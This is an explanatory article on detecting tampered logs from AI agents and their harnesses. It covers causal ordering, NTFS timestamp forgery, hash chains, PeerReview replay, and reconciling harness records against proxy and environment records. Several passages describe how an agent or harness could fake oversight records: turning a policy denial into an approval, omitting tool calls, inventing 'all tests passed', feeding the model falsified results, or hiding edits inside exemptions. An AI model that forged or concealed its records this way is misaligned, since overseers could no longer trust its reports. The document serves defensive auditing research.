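| Harness sends the refund order | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway receives the order | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gateway sends the payment notice | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Policy service receives the notice | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Policy service sends the approval | 1 | 2 | 2 |
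| Harness receives the approval | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The order has the list (1, 0, 0) and the approval has (1, 2, 2), so the order came first. A program can establish this from these two entries without following the whole chain. A dishonest harness could write false counters in its own log, but the policy service and the gateway would still have the originals.

Both methods require information that ordinary logs may lack. Each message needs an identifier that both the sender and the recipient record. Each writer should number its entries, which preserves their order and shows where entries are missing. Each action also needs a parent identifier that points to the action that caused it, so a program can trace a refund back through the tool call to the agent's request. Losing one entry can break this chain. *Improve filtering out middle span by SpanExportingPredicate* (quaff, 2023), a report to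 a software project, describes a trace of three linked operations from which the middle one had been filtered out. The display tool then warned that the last operation had an invalid parent.

Identifiers can only show causes that pass through the logged system. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who makes a second request there. The system has no record of the call and may order the second request before the first. A manager who approves a refund by phone creates the same problem, unless someone logs the call and links it to the approval.

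### Altered file dates

An agent with shell access creates and edits files, and the dates on those files are a second record of its work. The agent can also change those dates. *Breaking Time* (2025), a SANS Institute study of Linux file systems, includes the ordinary "touch" command among four ways to falsify them. Most research on detecting such changes concerns NTFS, the standard Windows file system.

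NTFS keeps two sets of four timestamps for each file, and each set covers creation, modification, access and changes to the file's own record. Ordinary programs can change the first set. *Timestamp Patterns in Windows Forensics*, by Luh and Galhuber, explains that normally only the Windows kernel changes the second. If someone backdates a file, the first set may therefore show an earlier creation time than the second. *NTFS forensics deep dive* (2026) calls this difference the most reliable single indicator of manipulation in NTFS.

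Ordinary use can produce the same mismatch. *Reconstructing Timelines* (Bouma, Jonker and colleagues, 2023) measures how eleven file operations change the eight timestamps. When a user moves a file from another drive, the first set keeps the old creation time and the second gets the time of the move. A forger can also remove the mismatch by changing the dates, moving the file within the drive and moving it back. *Artifacts for Detecting Timestamp Manipulation in NTFS on Windows and Their Reliability* (Palmbach and Breitinger, 2020) explains that renaming or moving a file within a drive copies the first set into the second.

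Investigators can also check timestamps against the change journal, a separate list of changes to files. Palmbach and Breitinger used three programs that forge timestamps on one test file each. Afterwards, all three files had a last-change time of 18:31:58 on 1 March 2019, but the journal showed changes to them at about 15:00 on 2 March. One of the programs had altered both sets of timestamps, but its forgery was still detectable from the journal.

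However, an administrator can delete the journal. Palmbach and Breitinger tested the journal and four other kinds of Windows record, and found that a capable attacker could erase or exploit every one. Some deletions leave their own traces. For example, deleting the journal adds an entry to a Windows event log.

Results on the reliability of timestamp rules differ widely. Luh and Galhuber detected altered timestamps in all but one of their test cases, and often identified the program responsible. *Analysis of Timestamp Manipulation Detection Tools* (dos Santos, 2024) reports a much worse result on a Windows 11 disk containing one file with deliberately altered timestamps. The program by Bouma and colleagues flagged that file, but it flagged 52,699 of the disk's 678,366 entries, or 7.8%. An investigator with only that list would be unlikely to find the forgery. A newer program, NTFS Log Tracker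 1.9, raised only five alerts. It didn't detect the altered timestamps, but one alert showed that someone had run the forgery program.

The false alarms occur partly because the rules describe how particular software behaves, and software changes. Dos Santos compared Windows 11 timestamps with expected patterns in 13 test cases and found mismatches in six. Microsoft Office files followed still other patterns. A rule such as "a result follows its request" does not change with a software update, so agent monitors should rely on such rules where they can.

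Forging a consistent history is still difficult. In *Understanding Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering* (Vanini, Gruber and colleagues, 2025), ten students tried to swap the order of an email and a download on a running Windows computer. Some worried about copies on a mail server they couldn't reach, and others about databases that number their rows in order, where a changed time would no longer fit the sequence. Their changes also left new traces, and some students created more by trying to erase them. The study did not measure how often an investigator would catch the tampering.

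### Harmless causes of impossible times

Most of the causes below leave a recognisable pattern:

| Cause | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Time zone or daylight saving time | One writer's times differ from the others' by whole hours (half or quarter hours in some regions), while minutes and seconds agree |
| Clock correction | One writer's times jump backwards or forwards, while its entry numbers keep rising in order |
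| Clock never set | Times fall on or near a default date, such as 1 January 1970 |
| Buffered writes | Entries arrive late and in batches, and their order in the file differs from the order of their timestamps |
| Copied or replaced file | The modification date is earlier than the creation date, or the creation date is that of a deleted file |
| Timestamp written by the model | The time is suspiciously round, repeats a time from the prompt, or differs from the harness's time by no fixed amount |

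A program that buffers entries holds them in memory and writes them later. According to Bouma and colleagues, Windows may write a file's last access time to disk up to an hour late. Honeycomb's *Spans in a trace appear out of order* explains that when an entry has no event time, the monitoring service uses the entry's arrival time instead, which can put events in the wrong order. Logs should keep the event time and the arrival time in separate fields.

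Replaced files matter for agents because some editing tools save a new version and then replace the old file with it. If this happens within about 15 seconds, Windows gives the new file the old one's creation date. Bouma and colleagues note that Windows does this to support safe saving but doesn't check why the file was replaced.

Timestamps written by the model are the least reliable. A language model has no clock, so when it writes "completed at 10:02" in a report, it has either copied the time from its prompt or a tool result, or made it up. A program that treats this as a measured time may conclude that an effect came before its request, even when nothing went wrong. The harness should timestamp every entry itself and label any time in the model's text as reported by the model.

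Checking how many entries have the same fault also helps identify the cause. A wrong time zone normally affects every entry that a writer makes with that setting, and a clock error affects all of the writer's entries until someone corrects it. If the timestamp on one refund is an hour early but the gateway's other entries from the same minutes are right, a time zone error in the gateway's clock can't explain it. A shift of exactly one hour is weak evidence of a time zone error on its own, since a forger could choose the same shift.

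### How tracing tools adjust timestamps

Engineers often view an agent's run in a distributed tracing tool, which combines records from several services into one timeline. Each operation is a "span" with a start time, a duration and usually a parent span. When the services' clocks disagree, a child span can appear to start before its parent. Jaeger, a widely used tracing tool, can automatically adjust a child's times if the child seems to start before its parent or end after it, according to the code documentation in pkg.go.dev's *Package adjuster* (2025).

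The adjustment makes timelines easier to read. On the mainframe with the 26-second error, a transaction that took 56.5 milliseconds seemed to take over 26 seconds. Letting Jaeger correct errors of up to 30 seconds fixed the display (colinpaice.blog). But with the same setting, Jaeger could move the gateway's refund from 10:02:10 to a time after the request, so a reviewer would see a normal refund. The adjustment could also hide a forged timestamp in this way.

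The adjustment also depends on assumptions that may not suit agents. According to tianpan.co's *The Trace Timeline Whose Timestamps Were Stamped by the Client Clock* (2026), it assumes that parent and child spans last about equally long, which is almost never true when a language model is generating text. A child can also validly outlast its parent if the parent starts a task and doesn't wait for it. Honeycomb gives an example in which a parent ran for 2.5 milliseconds and its children ran for more than 2.5 seconds. A checker that treated every such case as impossible would produce false alarms.

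DaoCloud's *Clock offset in trace data* links to one of the discussions Jaeger's developers have had about these problems, titled "Clock Skew Adjuster considered harmful", and to a request for a way to display unadjusted traces. Consistency checks should use the original timestamps and store any correction in a separate field, with the reason for it. An investigator can then see both the gateway's 10:02:10 timestamp and how large a clock error would be needed to explain it.

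## How distributed systems expose a machine that contradicts itself

Checks on the order of events are unreliable if a machine can rewrite its own log. In the example of the three logs that form a cycle, the harness may have rewritten its approval entry. Researchers who study distributed systems, in which machines work together over a network, have developed defences that make a machine commit to its history as it goes along, so a later change will conflict with something it has already signed.

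### A hash chain with four entries

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and finding two texts with the same fingerprint is not feasible. A hash chain uses these fingerprints to link log entries. If cᵢ is the content of entry i, fᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's fingerprint and H is the hash function, the fingerprint of entry i is

fᵢ = H(fᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

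The chain starts from a fixed value, f₀, so f₄ depends on all four entries. The table shows a log of the refund before and after someone changes the denial to an approval. The fingerprints are invented and have two characters, whereas real ones often have 64.

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint | Content after the edit | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent asks to refund $480 | 7a | Agent asks to refund $480 | 7a |
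| 2 | Denied | c4 | Approved | 19 |
| 3 | Refund call: success | 3e | Refund call: success | e0 |
| 4 | Message to customer: refund refused | 91 | Message to customer: refund refused | 5b |

Entry 3 of the original log includes c4, the fingerprint of entry 2. After the edit, entry 2 has the fingerprint 19, so the check at entry 3 fails. The forger can replace c4 with 19, but that changes the fingerprint of entry 3, so the check at entry 4 then fails. Once the forger corrects entry 4 too, the log has no errors left. Changing entry 4 itself is even easier, because no later entry includes its fingerprint.

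A hash chain therefore protects a log only if someone else has a recent fingerprint, which a signed commitment provides. After entry 4, the harness signs the statement "entry 4 has fingerprint 91" with its private key and sends it to the payment gateway. If the harness later presents the edited log, the gateway's operator can recalculate the fingerprints, get 5b for entry 4 instead of 91, and see that the log has changed. The operator can also prove this to a third party, since nobody without the harness's key could have signed the statement.

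*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a related method for protecting log entries written before an attacker takes over the machine that holds them. The method takes little computation and stops the attacker from reading those entries, or from changing or destroying them undetected. The machine uses a secret key to calculate a check code for each entry, then derives the next key with a one-way function and discards the old key. An attacker who finds the current key can't work out the earlier ones.

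Neither method ensures that new entries are true, and a false entry in a hash chain passes verification just as a true one does. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes an email in which Kelsey warned that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

### Two histories with the same signature

A dishonest operator can also keep two logs. Suppose the harness gives an auditor the original log and the gateway the edited one, with a signed commitment for each. Each log passes its own checks, but the auditor has a signature on fingerprint 91 for entry 4, and the gateway has one on 5b for the same entry. A correct harness keeps only one log, so it would never sign both. Together, the signatures prove that the harness is faulty or that someone else has its key. The proof doesn't depend on accurate clocks or rules about refunds, and a third party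 can check it without trusting the auditor or the gateway.

Comparing commitments to different entries takes one more step. If the auditor has a commitment to entry 4 and the gateway has one to entry 6, the two fingerprints should differ even if both come from the same history. The auditor therefore asks for entries 5 and 6 and calculates forward from its own fingerprint, 91. If the result doesn't match the gateway's fingerprint, the commitments belong to different histories.

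Nobody will notice the conflict unless the recipients compare their commitments. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) therefore requires clients to pass each commitment to auditors as soon as they receive it. Auditors can divide the work, but at least one must check each commitment. The method also assumes that at least one auditor is incorruptible. A log operator who knows that nobody will audit a new entry can change it undetected.

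Long hash chains are slow to check. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a chain, but only 3 KB with their own design. Their design uses a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint remains at the top. In the four-entry log, an auditor can confirm entry 2 with only the fingerprint of entry 1 and the joint fingerprint of entries 3 and 4. A tree for 80 million events has 27 levels, so a proof needs only a few dozen fingerprints.

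### PeerReview

A machine can keep a perfect log of bad behaviour, so someone must also check what the log contains. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system in which machines check each other. They call each machine a node, and a node is correct if it follows the agreed protocol and faulty if it doesn't. PeerReview works as follows:

1. Each node keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives and of its other inputs and outputs. It also saves occasional snapshots of its state.
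2. When a node sends a message, it attaches an authenticator, which is a signed commitment to its log up to and including that message. The recipient logs the message and returns an acknowledgement with an authenticator of its own.
3. Recipients forward the authenticators to the sender's witnesses, a set of other nodes with the job of checking it. The witnesses request the sender's log and confirm that every authenticator fits a single chain.
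4. A witness loads a snapshot into a reference copy of the node's software, replays the logged inputs and compares the outputs with those in the log. Any difference proves a fault.
5. If a node doesn't respond, the others mark it as "suspected" until it does. If a witness has proof of a fault, the node is "exposed", and any other node can check the proof for itself.

In one example from the paper, a server with 10 units of storage grants 8 to one client and 5 to another at the same time. Each client sees a normal grant. The server could try to hide the fault by keeping a separate log for each client, but the witnesses would receive authenticators from both clients, and no single chain could contain them all. If the server keeps one log instead, the replay fails because the reference software would not have made the second grant.

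The same method could show whether the harness moved the approval in its log. The refund order would carry an authenticator covering every earlier entry. If the approval wasn't among those entries, the harness couldn't insert it later without contradicting the authenticator the gateway already holds.

PeerReview has two guarantees. The first is completeness: if a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, even indirectly, then every correct node eventually exposes or permanently suspects it or a faulty accomplice. Correct nodes also permanently suspect any node that never acknowledges a message from one of them. The second guarantee is accuracy: a correct node never exposes another correct node or suspects it forever. Both depend on six assumptions:

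- The software is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs.
- Messages between correct nodes eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying.
- The hash function is secure.
- Each node has a signing key tied to its identity, and nobody can forge a correct node's signature.
- Witnesses have a reference copy of the software that can save and load snapshots.
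- Each faulty node has at least one correct witness.

If the last assumption fails, PeerReview may miss faults, but it still won't expose a correct node.

Completeness covers only faults that affect messages. A faulty weather station may report a light breeze as a gale, and replaying its software won't reveal this, because the false reading is an input. PeerReview also can't detect behaviour that follows the protocol but defeats its purpose. Because it finds faults after they have affected someone, Haeberlen and colleagues consider it insufficient on its own where the harm is irreversible, such as when a cash machine pays out money.

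Researchers tested PeerReview on a network file system, a peer-to-peer email service and a system in which viewers pass streamed video to each other. In the email test, three faulty nodes denied that a stored object existed. PeerReview exposed them after their first false replies, and the service restored the object from its archive. In the video test, one of 100 clients refused to forward content, and the others stopped sending it any. The researchers also found several bugs in the email software, because timing errors that occurred in only the original run or only the replay made the two differ. A failed replay can therefore result from an honest programming mistake.

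The overhead was substantial in some tests. An empty request to the file server took 1,624 microseconds instead of 78, mainly because of the signatures. With two witnesses per server, each server handled about a third as many requests, because it also had to replay two other servers' requests. In the email service, five witnesses per node increased average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

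Costs also rise with the number of nodes. If 10% of nodes may be faulty, guaranteeing a correct witness for every faulty node in a network of 10,000 takes 1,000 witnesses each. Accepting a small risk makes this much cheaper. If a fraction φ of nodes is faulty, the chance that all ψ of a node's randomly chosen witnesses are faulty is about φ^ψ. Keeping the risk for the whole network below one in a million then requires

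10,000 × 0.1^ψ ≤ 0.000001

so ψ = 10 witnesses per node are enough. By also forwarding only a random sample of the authenticators, the email service could grow from about 130 nodes to more than 10,000, according to the researchers' projections.

### Catching cheats in a computer game

PeerReview has to be built into each application, which requires access to the source code. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) removes this requirement by running unmodified software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. The virtual machine logs network messages and the exact moment of every unpredictable input, such as a hardware interrupt. An auditor then replays the log on a trusted copy of the same software.

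The researchers used this to look for cheating in the online shooting game Counterstrike. They downloaded 26 real cheats from discussion forums and judged that replay would detect all of them, since each had to be installed inside the game's virtual machine. They tested four, and in each case the cheater failed the audit and the honest players passed.

However, only four of the 26 cheats would be detectable no matter how they were implemented. One of the four is unlimited ammunition. If a player with 30 rounds fires 31 shots, no correct run of the game can produce that record. The other 22 might escape detection if someone redesigned them. For example, a program that aims the player's weapon could run outside the virtual machine and send false mouse movements into it. The replay would then succeed, because a skilled player could have made the same movements.

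The frame rate fell by 13%, from 158 to 137 frames per second, and the compressed log grew by 148 MB per hour. Replaying a recording of about 37 minutes took 33 minutes. In a test of audits during play, each player could audit two others at once, but the frame rate fell to 104.

### Finding database faults from cycles

Replay requires a reference copy of the software. Another method can find faults in a database using only what its clients wrote and read. Elle, a program by Kingsbury and Alvaro (2020), applies this method to transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that a database should keep from interfering with each other. Elle works out which transactions must have come before others, then looks for cycles.

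One cycle came from a test of the database TiDB. Three transactions used the same list, which initially contained 2 and 1:

| Transaction | What it read | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 2, 1 | 4 |
| T2 | nothing | 5 |
| T3 | 2, 1, 5, 4 | nothing |

T1's read didn't include the 5 that T2 added, so T1 came before T2. But T3's read showed the 5 ahead of the 4 that T1 added, so T2 came before T1. These orders can't both be true if TiDB isolates transactions as advertised. The cause was a retry feature, on by default, that repeated a transaction's writes despite a conflict.

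The test uses lists because a list preserves the order of its additions. If each transaction had overwritten a single value, T3 would have read only the last one. Each added number must be unique so that Elle can trace it to one transaction. Kingsbury and Alvaro prove that under these conditions, any cycle Elle reports is a real fault, unless the database has a worse fault, such as letting a transaction read data from a cancelled one. Elle can still miss faults, especially when clients don't learn whether their transactions succeeded.

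The program Elle found faults in all four databases tested, and almost all the faults were previously unknown. It checked hundreds of thousands of transactions in tens of seconds, while an earlier program often ran out of time or memory after a few hundred.

A fault of this kind could make two correct agents break a rule together. Suppose two sessions of the customer-service agent each read a payment's list of refunds, find it empty and add a refund of $480. A database that isolates the sessions would stop one of them. If both succeed, the refunds exceed the payment, but neither session's log contains a contradiction. A later read of the list would reveal a cycle in which each session must have come before the other. The investigator would then know to examine the database as well as the agents. This works only if the sessions' records are accurate and the shop stores refunds as a list with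 unique identifiers, because a field containing only "refunded" would not show their order.

### Replaying an agent

A language model doesn't meet the requirement for deterministic software, because it may give different replies to the same prompt. PeerReview handles other sources of unpredictability by logging their outcomes. For example, if tasks can finish in any order, the node logs the actual order and the replay uses it. An auditor can treat a model's replies the same way, as logged inputs to the harness.

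To replay the refund, the auditor would start a trusted copy of the harness and give it the logged customer message, the model's request for a $480 refund and the policy service's denial. A correct harness would refuse to run the call. If the log shows that the original harness sent the order to the gateway, the replay won't match the log, and the auditor has found a fault in the harness. The auditor doesn't need to write a rule about denials, because the trusted copy already contains one. The replay needs no new calls to the model, but it must use stored tool results instead of the real gateway, or the customer might receive a second refund.

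However, the trusted copy has to be correct. If an auditor replayed one of the n8n workflows that ignored a reviewer's Reject and used the same workflow as the reference, the replay would succeed every time because the reference has the same fault. The authorization rule would catch the fault, so replay and consistency rules are useful together.

Replay cannot show whether the model made the right choice. Suppose a malicious email leads the agent to request a refund for the wrong customer, and the policy service approves it. The harness carries out the request correctly, and the replay matches the log. Haeberlen and colleagues explain that, for their virtual machines, any behaviour that suitable inputs can produce counts as correct. A model's reply can contain almost any tool call, so by this standard most of what an agent might do wrong would count as correct.

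An attacker who controls the harness could also log a reply that the model never gave, much as a cheat could send false mouse movements to the game. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest keyboards that sign each keystroke. For an agent, the model's provider could similarly sign each reply along with a fingerprint of the prompt. The signature would prove where the reply came from, but an auditor would still have to judge whether it was a reasonable response to the prompt.

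### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) applies signed commitments to agents. Its program records each action as one event with eight fields: the model's proposed call, the policy verdict, any human approval, what ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the versions of the code, and any other agent that delegated the task. A single event with both a "deny" verdict and a completed call would therefore contradict itself. The code versions would help an auditor choose the right reference copy for a replay.

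The recorder links the events in a hash chain and groups them into batches, typically of 100. It combines each batch's fingerprints in a Merkle tree and links the result to the previous batch. It then publishes the final fingerprint on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The contents of the events stay private.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often each version of the recorder detected the change.

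| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and published fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Create a second history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the last event, which is unprotected for the same reason as entry 4 in the refund log. The researchers could detect second histories only by comparing them with the published fingerprints. There were no false alarms. These results mainly confirm that the program works as designed, since they follow from the mathematics.

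The full recorder adds little overhead for an agent. It took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for an ordinary text log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder prepares and signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. Most of these measurements used simulated agents, but a test on five real SWE-agent runs showed the same pattern.

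Publishing the fingerprints of 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, based on measured usage and assumed prices. At one event per second, an attacker who takes over the machine could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log. Batches of ten would reduce this to 10 seconds but raise the cost on the secondary network to $22.95. Many companies don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and two companies that both trust a timestamping service can use that instead.

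The recorder also makes logs easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for the policy check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the recorder's structured fields returned only that event. The test compared the recorder with a plain text log, so it doesn't show an advantage over existing monitoring products.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the recorder can't guarantee a complete log. A missing batch breaks the link between published fingerprints, but if the harness never passes an action to the recorder, every fingerprint will still match. They suggest running the gateway for tool calls on hardware that can prove which program it is running, so outsiders could check that the recorder was in place. They have not built this, and even then the recorder would miss a refund sent outside the gateway.

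## Comparing the harness's record with one kept outside it

To find an action that the harness never logged, an investigator needs an outside record, one that covers the same events but that neither the agent nor its harness controls. The investigator can then reconcile the two records by checking each entry in one against the other, in both directions, to find what either one lacks.

In July 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of a software start-up, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's files, sometimes left its file access out of the audit log. Korman reports in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that Copilot still returned the information from the file. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, a user could cause this simply by asking for a summary without a link to the document, which left an empty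 entry in the log. Microsoft has since fixed the fault. A separate record of Copilot's answers could have exposed it, because some answers would have summarised files with no matching access in the log.

### What a single record can show

Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness, because only the harness wrote the records. Three kept an append-only log, and the other thirteen did not. A language model searched the source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated the search and also found no record that could be checked independently of the harness.

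A hash chain would not have filled the gap. The researchers added one to aider, a programming harness, and then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a statement the model never made, saying that all the tests had passed. The hash chain still verified all 28 records.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could notice that a record had been altered. They had five harnesses run fourteen programming tasks, twice each, for up to seven minutes per run. They then copied 115 of the resulting records and removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy. Three language models and a panel of twenty people judged whether each record was altered, without seeing the other version.

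| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall. It was about nine times as likely to flag an altered copy as an unaltered record, whereas Gemini was twice as likely. These rates apply to careful forgeries, which the researchers had refined until a Claude model shown both versions side by side could not reliably pick out the altered one.

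The models that read the records correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But each model also had to quote the passages behind its answers and mark which ones had support beyond the agent's own words, and the shares they marked were 18 to 55 percentage points too high.

Missing entries were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 directly whether aider's records were faithful, it doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. It doubted all 14 with the added statement, which described a test run that had no output in the record. A missing entry often creates no such conflict with the entries around it.

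### The reconciliation procedure

Every harness has to call the model, and it has to act on its environment to get anything done. These are the two places to put an outside record. The procedure below follows Dai and colleagues, with small additions for payments:

1. Record both boundaries. On the model side, a proxy logs every request to the model and every reply. On the environment side, a monitor logs the programs that start, how they end and which files change. For payments, the gateway's log does this job. The harness must not be able to write to the outside record or get around it.
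2. Split both records into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. Each record format needs its own short rule for this.
3. List the exemptions before reading the data. These are units that the harness may properly write even though the outside record has no copy. Define them by their place in the record, never by their wording, or a forger could copy the wording.
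4. Run the omission check. Take each unit in the outside record and look for it in the harness's record. Any unit that is missing there is an omission.
5. Run the fabrication check. Take each unit in the harness's record and look for it in the outside record. Any unit without a match or an exemption is a fabrication or a rewrite.
6. Count repeated actions. If the gateway paid $480 twice, the harness's record needs two matching entries.

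Suppose that the harness in the refund example falsified its record to hide the policy service's denial. The comparison might look like this:

| Outside record | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests a $480 refund | Model requests a $480 refund | Match |
| Harness tells the model "denied" | Harness tells the model "approved" | Rewrite |
| Gateway pays $480 | Refund call: success | Match |
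| Model writes "refund refused" | none | Omission |
| none | Model writes "a manager approved this" | Fabrication |

Both checks find the rewrite because each record lacks the other's version. In the harness's record, the agent asks for a refund, receives approval and pays, so that record contains no contradiction on its own. The contradictions appear only when it is compared with the outside record. The checks need neither rules about refunds nor accurate clocks, because they compare the entries' contents, not their times.

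Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that financial auditing standards already separate "occurrence", meaning that recorded events happened, from "completeness", meaning that every event was recorded. The fabrication check tests occurrence, and the omission check tests completeness.

Systems with several agents need more recording points. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose five: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and task delegations. A separate recorder at each point would number its entries. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements.

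### How many alterations the checks found

Dai and colleagues first ran both checks on aider's 28 deliberately false records. The checks found every missing reply and every added statement. They also found 98 of the 115 altered copies that the readers had judged. Fifteen of the 17 missed copies were in SWE-agent's format, for which the researchers had run only the omission check.

Testing on those 115 copies favors the checks, because the researchers wrote the rules while working with the same records. They therefore tried the checks on records from new runs in which the agent used DeepSeek V4 Pro or GPT-5.5. They finalized every rule and exemption before any of the GPT-5.5 records existed.

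| Records | Fabrications found | Rewrites found | Omissions found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 43 of 44 | 109 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 29 of 30 | 64 of 66 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two harnesses added later | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 21 | 52 of 56 |

The last row includes a correction. The scoring program at first misread one harness's database export and missed five omissions. The same check found them once the researchers had decoded the export correctly.

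The fabrication check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records from the first three GPT-5.5 harnesses and none of the 56 from the other two. A check that never flagged anything would give the same result, so the researchers also compared 199 unaltered records with the outside record of a different task, and the check flagged all 199. They also tested the checks against an adversary that knew the rules, found one gap, and closed it.

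These results are much better than those of any reader, but they cover only a narrow kind of tampering, in which a script made one change to each record. The true false alarm rate may also be above zero. If the runs were independent, 84 records without a false alarm would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 3.5%, at 95% confidence.

### Why the exemptions must come first

In the DeepSeek runs, the false alarm rate depended heavily on the list of exemptions. With only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, the fabrication check flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records, or 32%. After they added more exemptions, it flagged one record.

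Most of the 37 had the same harmless cause. A harness normally sends each tool output back to the model, so the proxy sees a copy. The run ends before the last output is sent, so that output appears in the harness's record but not in the proxy's log, and it looks like a fabrication. The researchers had foreseen this for one harness, cline, but not for SWE-agent, which accounted for 27 of the 37. Another four records came from aider, which prints an error message when the model's edit is malformed. The message then appears in the record as though the model had written it.

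The additions were reasonable, but the figure of 1 in 115 is too favourable. The researchers wrote the new exemptions after seeing the records they cover, and almost any check can reach a low false alarm rate this way. An auditor using the original list would have faced 37 suspicious records. The GPT-5.5 runs are the fair test of the longer list, because it was already fixed by then. The check raised no false alarms in those runs.

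Each exemption also creates a blind spot. The only rewrite that the checks missed in the first three GPT-5.5 harnesses changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. In the later cline runs, an exemption for shortened outputs also hid a false test result. An auditor should keep the list of exemptions short and report how many findings each one removed, so that others can look at them.

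### The tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records

The omission check also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent often discarded a reply with several tool calls, along with its own rejection of that reply. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of the 412 tool calls (9%) made through SWE-agent were missing from the saved records. The gaps affected 19 of the 28 runs, and the check flagged 15 of those 19 under the thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

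Twenty-one of the missing calls came from replies that contained several calls. Another 14 had an argument called "timeout", which GPT-5.5 often added and SWE-agent doesn't accept. The remaining two are unexplained.

The missing calls point to a design fault, although an investigator could easily mistake them for concealment because the record doesn't show that the agent asked to run a command. Whether a call went missing depended on the form of the reply, not on what the command would have done. The harness had also refused these calls, so a monitor on the environment side should show no matching programs. An agent or attacker hiding its work would be more likely to leave out commands that did run.

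The gaps still matter for an investigation, because a refused attempt can be evidence. If an agent tried to delete a customer database and SWE-agent refused the call because of its format, the saved record would not contain the attempt.

Among 365 unaltered records from all the runs with the three main models, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader. Of these, 31 came from SWE-agent, and the other two were aider records that lacked a summary by the model. Some omissions are less serious. In six of the later cline runs, the check reported long file contents that cline had only stored in shortened form.

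### When the harness misleads the model too

A harness can defeat a model-side record by sending the model the same false information that it writes in its own log. Suppose a test fails and the harness changes the output to "passed" before sending it to the model. The proxy logs the false output it receives from the harness, so the two records agree even though both are wrong.

Dai and colleagues built this case with mini-swe-agent, a smaller relative of SWE-agent. In 14 runs, added code changed the output of any failing test to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's record. The environment-side record included exit codes, the numbers programs return when they end, which are normally zero for success and nonzero for a failed test. Eleven of the runs had a failing result to misreport, and in all 11 the exit codes contradicted the harness's record. There were no false alarms in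 14 ordinary runs.

The model fixed the software fault in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false results. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged from the harness's record alone that the fault remained. When it also received the outside record, it wrongly concluded both times that the agent had fixed the fault. Two cases are few, but they show a danger of recording only one boundary, or of reading both records without comparing them, because the proxy's copy can make a false result look confirmed.

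An exit code can show that a test failed but not which part failed, and a program can return zero without having done its job. *RECEIPT* (2026), a study of how agents misread the results of commands, therefore checks whether a task succeeded by examining the final state of the system. For a refund, the equivalent is to check the customer's balance as well as whether the refund program ended normally.

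### What it costs and what it assumes

For the first three GPT-5.5 harnesses, the outside record needed to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. It actually took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the recorder kept every version. The proxy added a median delay of about 1.2 milliseconds per model call. The mechanism is about 230 lines of code, not counting the rules for each format.

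The method assumes that the harness can reach the model only through the proxy. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers blocked all other network access from the harness, and no connection bypassed the proxy. They also gave the harness and the outside monitor separate database accounts. A company whose agents have open internet access could not assume that the proxy is the only route to the model.

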